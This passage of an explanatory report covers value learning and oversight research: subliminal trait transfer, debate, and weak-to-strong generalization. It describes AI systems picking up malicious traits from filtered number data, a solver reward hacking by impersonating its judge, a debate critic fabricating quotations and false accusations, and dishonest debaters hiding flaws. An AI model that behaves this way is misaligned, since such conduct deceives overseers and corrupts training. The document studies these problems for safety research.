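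Few examples can still have a large effect on what a model does. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, found a way to measure fine-tuning's contribution to a single response. A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running total. The method runs the fine-tuned model and, at every layer, gives the same input to the matching layer of the pretrained model. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. Let *P* and *F* be the sums of these components over all layers, at the last token of the prompt. Then

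tuning contribution = ‖*F*‖ / (‖*P*‖ + ‖*F*‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the size of a vector. If *P* has size 9 and *F* has size 1, fine-tuning contributes 10%.

To test whether this component affects behavior, Nuti and colleagues weakened or strengthened it by up to 25% while models answered questions about their views. Strengthening it by 25% in a Llama 2 model raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. In eight of the nine models, the tuning contribution was also higher for chats than for ordinary web text, and it distinguished the two well. Prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training lowered the tuning contribution, which was usually lower still when the prompts succeeded.

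These results suggest that a value learned by imitation may have less influence on a model's responses to prompts that don't resemble its fine-tuning examples. They don't show whether training elicited the value or instilled it. The measure records only how much fine-tuning changed the model's computation, so a new habit of using bullet points could count as much as a new habit of candour.

### Copying a stronger model

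Imitation looks less impressive when the demonstrator knows things the learner doesn't. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes models trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated them highly, but they did no better on benchmarks than their base models. They had learned to write answers that were fluent, confident and well structured, but factually weak. More imitation data brought their style closer to ChatGPT's, but broad imitation either did not improve their scores on a test of factual questions or lowered them.

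This is a reason to be careful with LIMA's main result, which also depended on people's preferences between answers. The form of the loss helps explain why style transfers more easily than facts. A confident tone appears in every demonstration, so the model is trained on it thousands of times, whereas a given fact may appear once. Learning one fact also often doesn't help the model learn the next, as with the medical catalogue numbers that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used.

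The 2023 finding has not held up well as a general verdict on imitation. Distillation, which trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs, is now common. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) describes it as transferring much of the stronger model's performance. The results depend on what the student copies. A worked solution, like those that helped Cai and colleagues' models, shows a method that applies to other problems. In some forms of distillation, the student also receives the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the single token the teacher chose. The narrower claim, that copying finished answers on every subject improves style faster than knowledge, remains plausible.

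However, "style" includes much that matters for alignment. The imitation models were significantly less toxic than the models they started from because they had also picked up ChatGPT's way of handling toxic material, even when they had not picked up its knowledge.

### Traits with no visible sign

In all these cases, an observer could read the demonstrations and see what the model was supposed to copy. In 2025 Alex Cloud, a research fellow at Anthropic, and his colleagues reported that a model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its examples. They called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

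1. Researchers create a teacher by telling a model that it loves wolves, or by fine-tuning it to.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without mentioning wolves.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

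Nief, Fu and colleagues ran this experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Wolves appeared in up to 50% of the student's answers, against a baseline of 9%. Some students preferred the wolverine, which the count missed. Students can also pick up traits from ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. Students trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often and eagles 11 points more often, but the effect for owls was too small to distinguish from chance.

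In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok raised the possibility that some hint slipped through the filter. Cloud answered that even the model that generated the numbers does no better than chance at telling which ones are associated with a trait. By this report's definition of recognition, the student model acquires a trait that it does not recognize in its examples.

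According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later researchers found that transfer seems to depend on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removes the effect. An earlier explanation, in Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, was that a model can link a number such as 087 to the word "owl", so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. But students still acquire traits from data without such pairs.

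### The argument from a single step

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect transfer when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose one gradient step towards loving wolves moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated prompt, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* lists how much each output changes with each weight. The student, still at the starting weights, now takes one gradient step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, that step is ε*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where ε is a small positive number. The dot product of the two steps shows whether they point the same way:

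Δ · ε*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ = ε‖*J*Δ‖²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student's step never points away from the teacher's, and it points partly the same way whenever the new trait has changed the teacher's output on that prompt. Δ was the direction that increased the teacher's preference for wolves, so a small enough step slightly increases the student's preference too.

An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates this. Its fondness for wolves is 3*a* + *b*, and its answer to a number prompt is *a* + 2*b*. The teacher's step raises *a* by 3 and *b* by 1, which raises its answer to the number prompt by 5. To get closer to the teacher's answer, the student raises *a* by 0.5 and *b* by 1. This also raises the student's fondness for wolves by 2.5, although its training didn't involve wolves. In a model that started elsewhere, the same weights would have different effects.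 If its fondness for wolves were 3*a* − 2*b*, the student's change would lower it by 0.5.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over a full run, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

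The student never trained on digits or labels, yet it correctly identified an average of 55% of test digits, where guessing would give 10%. On 78% of training steps, its update pointed very slightly towards better digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the teacher's outputs just as well. So students that fit the same examples equally well can still differ greatly in what else they learn.

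*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument for this kind of network and adds that the number of meaningless outputs limits how much can pass from teacher to student. It also explains that noise works better than real images as training material because noise activates every part of the network, including the parts the teacher uses for digits.

### How much the student must share

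The Decoder reported that in the original experiments, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. A student apparently needed the same internal wiring as its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that this wiring doesn't have to encode meaningful associations. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened it if the trait were carried by meaningful associations, such as a cat lover writing more nines because cats have nine lives.

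A shared start turns out to help a great deal without being strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students from a family of small models called Pythia. They compared them with control students that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
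|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even in the last row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. Part of the signal turned out to be simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the effect, while students from another model family, OLMo, showed only 5% to 36%.

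Researchers still disagree about how robust the acquired traits are. Most experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it after full training in a small Pythia model. The effect also depends on the prompt. The Qwen student that favoured wolves in 50% of its answers had trained under Qwen's standard opening instructions. When the researchers left those out, the figure was 13%. Subliminal learning therefore often instils something narrower than a disposition, which would be stable across situations.

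A better reply for a defender of the bootstrapping objection is that the student already had a concept of wolves and could have played a wolf lover if prompted. On this view, training elicited a latent preference by an unusual route. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this view. Telling a model to love an animal has roughly the same effect as adding a particular vector to its internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector did not change a Qwen model's preferences, and students did not acquire preferences for those animals from the numbers either. A trait apparently has to be well represented in the model before it can spread this way.

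That reply works for the language models, but it doesn't cover the digit network. Its student began with the same random weights as its teacher and could not tell a 3 from an 8, so it had no latent competence for the training to bring out. The evidence therefore counts against premise 2 of the objection, which says that a learner must recognize a value to pick it up from examples. For a learner whose internal structure is close enough to its teacher's, matching the teacher's outputs can be enough.

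Supervisors are no better than students at recognizing such a trait. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still gave more unethical and dangerous answers. A developer who checks only the content of her training data could miss the trait. She also needs to know which model wrote the data and how that model behaves.

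## Debate

A supervisor who would miss a flaw in a model's answer may still recognize it when someone points it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a training method that relies on this. Two models each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Reinforcement learning updates both models, rewarding the winner and penalizing the loser. The debaters can be copies of one model, and after training it can answer users without a debate.

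The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best way to win is to give an answer that no opponent can refute.

### Down to one line

Suppose Alice writes in a fund description that investors paid $40,960 in charges last year. The judge can look at any of the 1,024 invoices but has no time to add them up. Bob says the figure is wrong. Alice must give one total for the first 512 invoices and another for the rest, and the two must add up to her figure. If her figure is wrong, at least one of these totals is wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. They then split that half in the same way.

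| Invoices in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $40,960 | $41,320 |
| 512 | $20,480 | $20,840 |
| 256 | $10,240 | $10,600 |
| … | … | … |
| 1 | $40 | $400 |

After ten rounds, one invoice is left. Alice says it is for $40, but the judge reads $400, so Bob wins. The judge has checked ten additions and read one line. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true subtotals in every round, and Bob would have had no error to point out. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below a very large number, where the judge only has to check additions and test whether a single number is prime.

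Their theorem generalizes this. A judge who hears from only one side can settle questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check. With debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the question's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly fixed amount of reading.

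The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a program that reliably applies the right test at the end. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, since neither people nor trained models meet these assumptions.

The bootstrapping objection therefore applies differently to debate, because the judge needs to recognize the decisive step in the argument but not the right answer. The judge in the invoice example did not know the total and could not have found the wrong invoice, but did have to know how to read an invoice and accept that it settled the matter.

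Someone also has to be able to show the judge that step, as an early experiment illustrates. Irving and colleagues trained a network to identify handwritten digits from six random bright pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters who could see the whole image then claimed different digits and took turns revealing bright pixels, six in total, to the same network as judge. The honest debater beat every possible lie on 88.9% of the images. Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, a debater would have to reveal a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules allowed only bright ones.

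### Flaws that nobody can find

Halving the invoices works because Bob knows which half is wrong. Without that knowledge, debate can run into what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater knows there must be a mistake but cannot find it.

For example, Alice may claim that a number hundreds of digits long is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but the test does not reveal them, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he has to pick one to challenge, he will probably pick a true one and lose the debate,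 even though he is right. Requiring Alice to write out every step would also be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short for an AI can be impossibly long in a form that people can check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob a different job:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
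2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she correctly says whether it was too high or too low. With the ten ranges, suppose for simplicity that exactly one contains a factor. Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false, which makes the whole claim false, and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and tries again, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore cannot gain by hiding a flaw that she cannot find herself.

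Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning on average without using vastly more computation than the prover. However, their bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few parts, and even ten would require a lot of computation.

An honest prover can also win, but only under two conditions. She must know the answer to every subclaim that might come up, and her argument must be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true together, it may be wrong up to 50% of the time. If it says only that most studies found a drug effective, and two thirds of them did, it can be wrong at most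 20% of the time. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.)

A correct argument loses if it is not stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, but it could matter for ethics, where people sometimes reach a surprising conclusion through a long chain of fine distinctions.

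The theory also assumes that training finds the strategies that the theory describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators, using questions about long passages. Neither role clearly improved. The provers' subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not get as far as testing obfuscated arguments.

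### A dispute about what matters

A debate can also fail to reach a claim that can be checked because the question does not involve one. Suppose a customer has asked not to hear about past losses, and the fund she is considering lost a third of its value in 2022. Alice thinks the fund's description should mention the loss anyway, and Bob thinks it should not.

1. Bob says that the news would make her sell in a panic the next time prices fell.
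2. Alice produces the firm's records, which show that customers who knew about the loss were no likelier to sell.
3. Bob accepts this but says that she would worry for months. Alice agrees.
4. Alice says that without the figure, the customer will think the fund safer than it is. Bob agrees.

The judge can check the records in step 2 much as one would check an invoice. After step 4, the debaters agree on all the relevant facts. They still disagree about whether it is worse to leave the customer with a false impression or to override her request and spoil her peace of mind, and the judge has to decide.

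Alice could keep arguing, perhaps by reminding the judge that he once said a doctor should give a patient bad news in a similar situation. This may expose an inconsistency, but he could remove it by changing his mind about the doctor instead. Every argument of this kind appeals to another of his value judgements, and the debate may end at a judgement that no further argument checks.

Factual disputes also end with something the judge accepts without argument, such as that an invoice is genuine. But an auditor could check the invoice against the bank's records, and people who disagree about almost everything else would read the same amount on it. Two judges who agree on every fact about the anxious customer can still reach opposite verdicts, and nothing in the debate would show which judge was mistaken.

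Sometimes the judge cannot be mistaken. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If they settle all such practical matters and the judge prefers warm beaches, Bali is the right answer because it is her vacation. A judge does not have the same authority over how a model should treat other people.

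Value disputes often depend on how several considerations compare, but a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the considerations and let the other challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly when the considerations add up, as invoices do, but may not work in general. They would also let a debater argue that a question has no clear answer, and the judge would reward a successful argument. That may well be the honest answer in the anxious customer's case, but the developer still has to decide what the model should do.

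### What judges gain from hearing both sides

Early experiments on debate between language models gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a story they could not see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weaker effects on several kinds of task where judges saw the same material as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that some of the gains with hidden stories probably came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from better checking.

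Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one earlier study accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) therefore used a better-calibrated judge, which still could not see the stories. The judge became more accurate as training made the debaters better at winning, but its accuracy did not improve significantly with consultancy.

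Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see all the information. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference.

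In the other two pairings, debate did not help. The critics were no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judges checked the solutions less often after receiving criticism. They took the criticism as testimony and summarized it instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern is what one would expect. A critic can show a judge the decisive step only if it can identify that step, and this helps only if the judge then checks it.

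Debate can also help a weak model supervise a stronger one. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argue about whether the answer to a science question is right. A weak model reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and a strong model trains on the labels. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) first trained the weak model on correct labels, with debates between copies of the strong model as extra context. They report that a strong model trained on the weak model's labels did better on a set of language benchmarks. The weak model learned its standard from the correct labels, and the debates helped it apply that standard.

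### Whether argument changes the judge's standards

In all these cases, debate helps the judge apply standards it already has, or learns from someone else, to more questions. Debate could do more if listening to arguments also improved those standards.

The nearest evidence concerns factual beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy on the question under debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence,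 raised accuracy to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve among people who heard from a single consultant.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate changed people's general beliefs by asking other participants about a related claim that their debate had not covered. These participants were 58.4% accurate, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Debate corrected some particular judgements, but the evidence that it also changed the general beliefs behind them is weak.

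Weaker AI models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters, from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debates to 8% afterwards.

None of this shows whether debate can improve someone's values. Irving and colleagues asked in 2018 whether it could talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. But the experimenter has to know which answers are biased, so the criterion version of the objection applies here too. Carro and colleagues could look up whether supersonic aircraft had existed, but moral answers can't be checked that way. If a judge comes to think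 that a customer's request matters more than giving her a full picture, the debate may have taught him something or merely persuaded him. The winning debater gets the same reward in both cases, because the reward depends only on the judge's verdict.

Even a real improvement in a person's standards might not affect the model. Irving and colleagues expect human time to be scarce, so they suggest letting a reward model judge most debates. The reward model would reflect a change in people's standards only if developers collected new human verdicts and retrained it.

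### What the debaters learn

The clearest evidence on how debate changes the debaters comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller Gemini model with fixed weights judged the solutions, and neither model received the correct answers.

When the larger model wrote solutions without a critic, it soon learned to fool the judge. For example, by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed close to its peak. Training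 on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that result and training without the critic.

Debate rewarded accuracy even when the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. The solver gave wrong answers at first but learned to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about dispositions, since an instruction to deceive is much easier to override than a trained tendency to deceive would be. Kenton and colleagues left testing debate against such a tendency to later work.

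The critic learned worse habits. In some runs, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws. But it earned its reward by getting solutions rejected, so although it often conceded early in training, it rarely did by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. With no word limit, it won almost every debate because long arguments persuaded the judge, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit also left it less room to explain subtle mistakes.

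The solver and the critic were the same network with different prompts, so debate made one model more accurate in one role and less honest in the other, and both changes helped it win. As with ordinary raters, a debater that optimizes only for winning behaves like an honest one as long as it cannot get away with lying. Lying may succeed when a flaw is too hard to find, or when the verdict depends on the judge's values and the debater can predict which answers the judge will favor. Kenton and colleagues warn that AI judges may have much more trouble distinguishing persuasive arguments from sound ones on such questions, and their experiment did not include any.

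Winning debates also does not show what a model will do without an opponent. The solver wrote each solution before the critic replied, and it did well on problems it had not trained on, so it had not merely learned to correct itself under criticism. But a critic was there to attack its mistakes throughout training. To find out whether a fund adviser trained this way would mention the risks without an opponent, a developer would have to observe it when it had good reason to think that none would reply.

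## Weak supervision and no supervision

Debate helps a supervisor reach better verdicts. In 2023 a team at OpenAI instead trained a more capable model on a supervisor's verdicts, mistakes included, and measured whether the model could learn to do better than the supervisor. If it can, someone who recognizes a value only roughly may still be able to train a model that recognizes it well.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

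Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They gave a small language model the role of the person and a large one the role of the advanced system. For each task they carried out three training runs:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
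2. They fine-tuned the large model on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. This model is the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

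Suppose the supervisor sorts 70% of fund descriptions correctly, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 78%. The student's PGR is (78 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 40%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 70% and have a PGR of zero.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins:

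| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | A change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, including ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions, even against the labels. For the widest gap between models, this raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% |
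| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Training a series of ever larger models, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the answers without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

Predicting people's preferences is the task closest to learning values, because it produces the reward model that developers use to shape conduct. With a PGR of 10%, if the supervisor agreed with people 60% of the time and the ceiling were 75%, the student would reach only 61.5%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and they left open why this task went so much worse than the language benchmarks.

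"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that a strong model already represents the important tasks well, so the weak supervisor only has to elicit what the model knows, not teach it anything new. Some of the paper's results support this. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, and a prompt cannot add a new ability to the weights.

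But we cannot conclude from the PGR alone that training only elicited what the model already knew. Burns and colleagues treat the ceiling as everything the strong model knows, yet fine-tuning on correct or mostly correct labels can teach as well as elicit. They also found that weak labels changed the student internally. A simple classifier trained on correct labels to read the base model's final layer averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels first and then trained the same kind of classifier, it reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The flawed labels had made the correct distinction easier to find, which is hard to describe as either pure eliciting or pure teaching. This is one more reason to treat latency as a matter of degree.

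Burns and colleagues say their experiment may be easier than the real problem, partly because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. A student with a human supervisor might therefore learn to predict the supervisor's judgments, including the mistaken ones. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did.

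Second, the large models' pretraining data included answers to many similar questions, written by people who could do the tasks. A superhuman skill might appear nowhere in human text, which could make it harder to elicit. In one attempt to avoid this problem, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much stronger vision model pretrained without category labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

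### Why mistakes do not always pass on

It is odd that this works, because a large enough network trained on unlimited labels from the supervisor should reproduce the supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of such imitation in the preference task. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the student had finished one pass through the data.

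An invented case shows why the student does better in the meantime. Ten fund descriptions mislead customers in the same way but use different words. The supervisor labels eight of them misleading and the other two fair, because those two happen to sound modest. The student treats all ten as alike, so it gives them the same label. Labelling them all "misleading" contradicts only two of the supervisor's labels, while "fair" would contradict eight, so training the student to match the labels pushes it towards "misleading". It then gets all ten right, although its supervisor got only eight.

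*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves a general version of this. The theorem assumes that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and that the student usually gives neighbours the same label. The student then cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making further errors nearby. Similar reasoning covers examples that the supervisor did not label.

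They tried this on film reviews, with a supervisor that was only a crude rule. The rule called a review positive if "incredible" appeared in it more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words could copy the rule exactly and learn nothing else. The researchers' student worked from a pretrained network's summary of each review, where a paraphrase stays close to the original. These are the error rates, with the student's taken from the worst of five runs:

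| Reviews | Rule | Limit that the theory gives for the student | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, not labelled | No label | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, not labelled | No label | 33% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The theory guaranteed an improvement only for negative reviews, where Lang and colleagues measured much stronger links between wrongly and correctly labelled examples. The student also did far better than guessing on reviews the rule did not label, though all these results come from one small experiment.

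This matters for the bootstrapping objection because the student needed an inductive bias, in the form of a way to tell which reviews were similar, but did not need to know already which ones were positive. Similarly, a model that groups fund descriptions by the impression they leave on a reader could use rough labels to learn which groups people call misleading.

The same theory explains which mistakes a student will inherit. If the supervisor never notices distorted graphs, every description with a distorted graph carries the wrong label, and no nearby examples correct it. A student that understands its supervisor very well may also be able to represent "descriptions she would miss" as a separate group, and then it can fit her mistakes without making errors elsewhere. The first difference on Burns and colleagues' list could do damage in this way, and the problem would get worse as models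 come to understand people better.

### Prior knowledge as a discount

The benefit of prior knowledge can be calculated in some simple settings. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represent each prompt and response as a list of *d* numbers, which is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A feature such as candour is a direction in that space, and part of the reward depends on how far a point lies along it. The student has to find this direction, and pretraining has already narrowed the search to a smaller *s*-dimensional subspace that contains it.

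They prove that a student with this knowledge can find the feature from about *s*<sup>1.5</sup> examples. A learner without it, which draws its examples from the whole space, needs at least about *d*. If *s* is 100 and *d* is 10,000, then 100<sup>1.5</sup> = 1,000 examples are enough for the student, while the other learner needs at least 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Roughly, the student has 100 unknown numbers to work out and the other learner has 10,000. The exponent is 1.5 rather than 1 because a few of the student's examples fall outside the subspace and disrupt its learning, so the proof uses smaller learning steps.

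A lower bound of 10,000 examples does not rule out learning. Awano and Suzuki cite earlier work by Chen and Meka showing that about *d* examples are also enough without the subspace, at least when the reward is a polynomial function of the feature. If the bootstrapping objection were right, a learner without the relevant prior knowledge would fail however many examples it saw. Here it succeeds with about ten times as many examples as it would need with that knowledge, so prior knowledge reduces the number of examples needed but is not required for learning.

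Even the learner that knows the subspace does not start with the concept. In 100 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with the right one by about 0.1, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is complete overlap.

The guaranteed reduction in examples also disappears when *s* is too large. With *s* = 1,000, the formula gives about 32,000 examples, more than the 10,000 that suffice with no knowledge of the subspace. The guarantee falls below the lower bound only when *s* is less than *d*<sup>2/3</sup>, which is about 464 here. Vague prior knowledge may still help in practice, but this theorem does not show that it does.

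The proof makes strong assumptions. The networks have two layers, and the analysis covers whether the first layer finds the feature, not whether the second layer turns it into accurate rewards. The inputs are random, and nearly all follow a bell curve within the subspace. With *s* = 100, the share of inputs from outside the subspace must be much smaller than one in ten. The reward must also be the same at equal distances on either side along the direction, which rules out the simplest case, where more candour always earns a higher reward.

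The weak teacher must also be closely aligned with the feature before it teaches the student. With the training method that Awano and Suzuki analyse, the teacher would need about *d*<sup>2</sup>*s* examples to learn a feature like the one in their simulation, or 10 billion with these numbers. A better method might need far fewer. Still, the student needs fewer examples partly because its teacher has already learned the concept, so the result answers the conceptual version of the objection but doesn't address the criterion version.

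The simulation used 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace. The student's successful neurons closely matched the feature within 10,000 steps, while a comparison network had not finished learning it after 20 million. This difference overstates how much the subspace helped, because the comparison network also learned from labels in a less useful form. Also, 128 is slightly above 1,024<sup>2/3</sup>, so the theorem does not guarantee an advantage over every rival in this simulation.

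### Handing the problem to AI agents

By 2026 AI agents were doing this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

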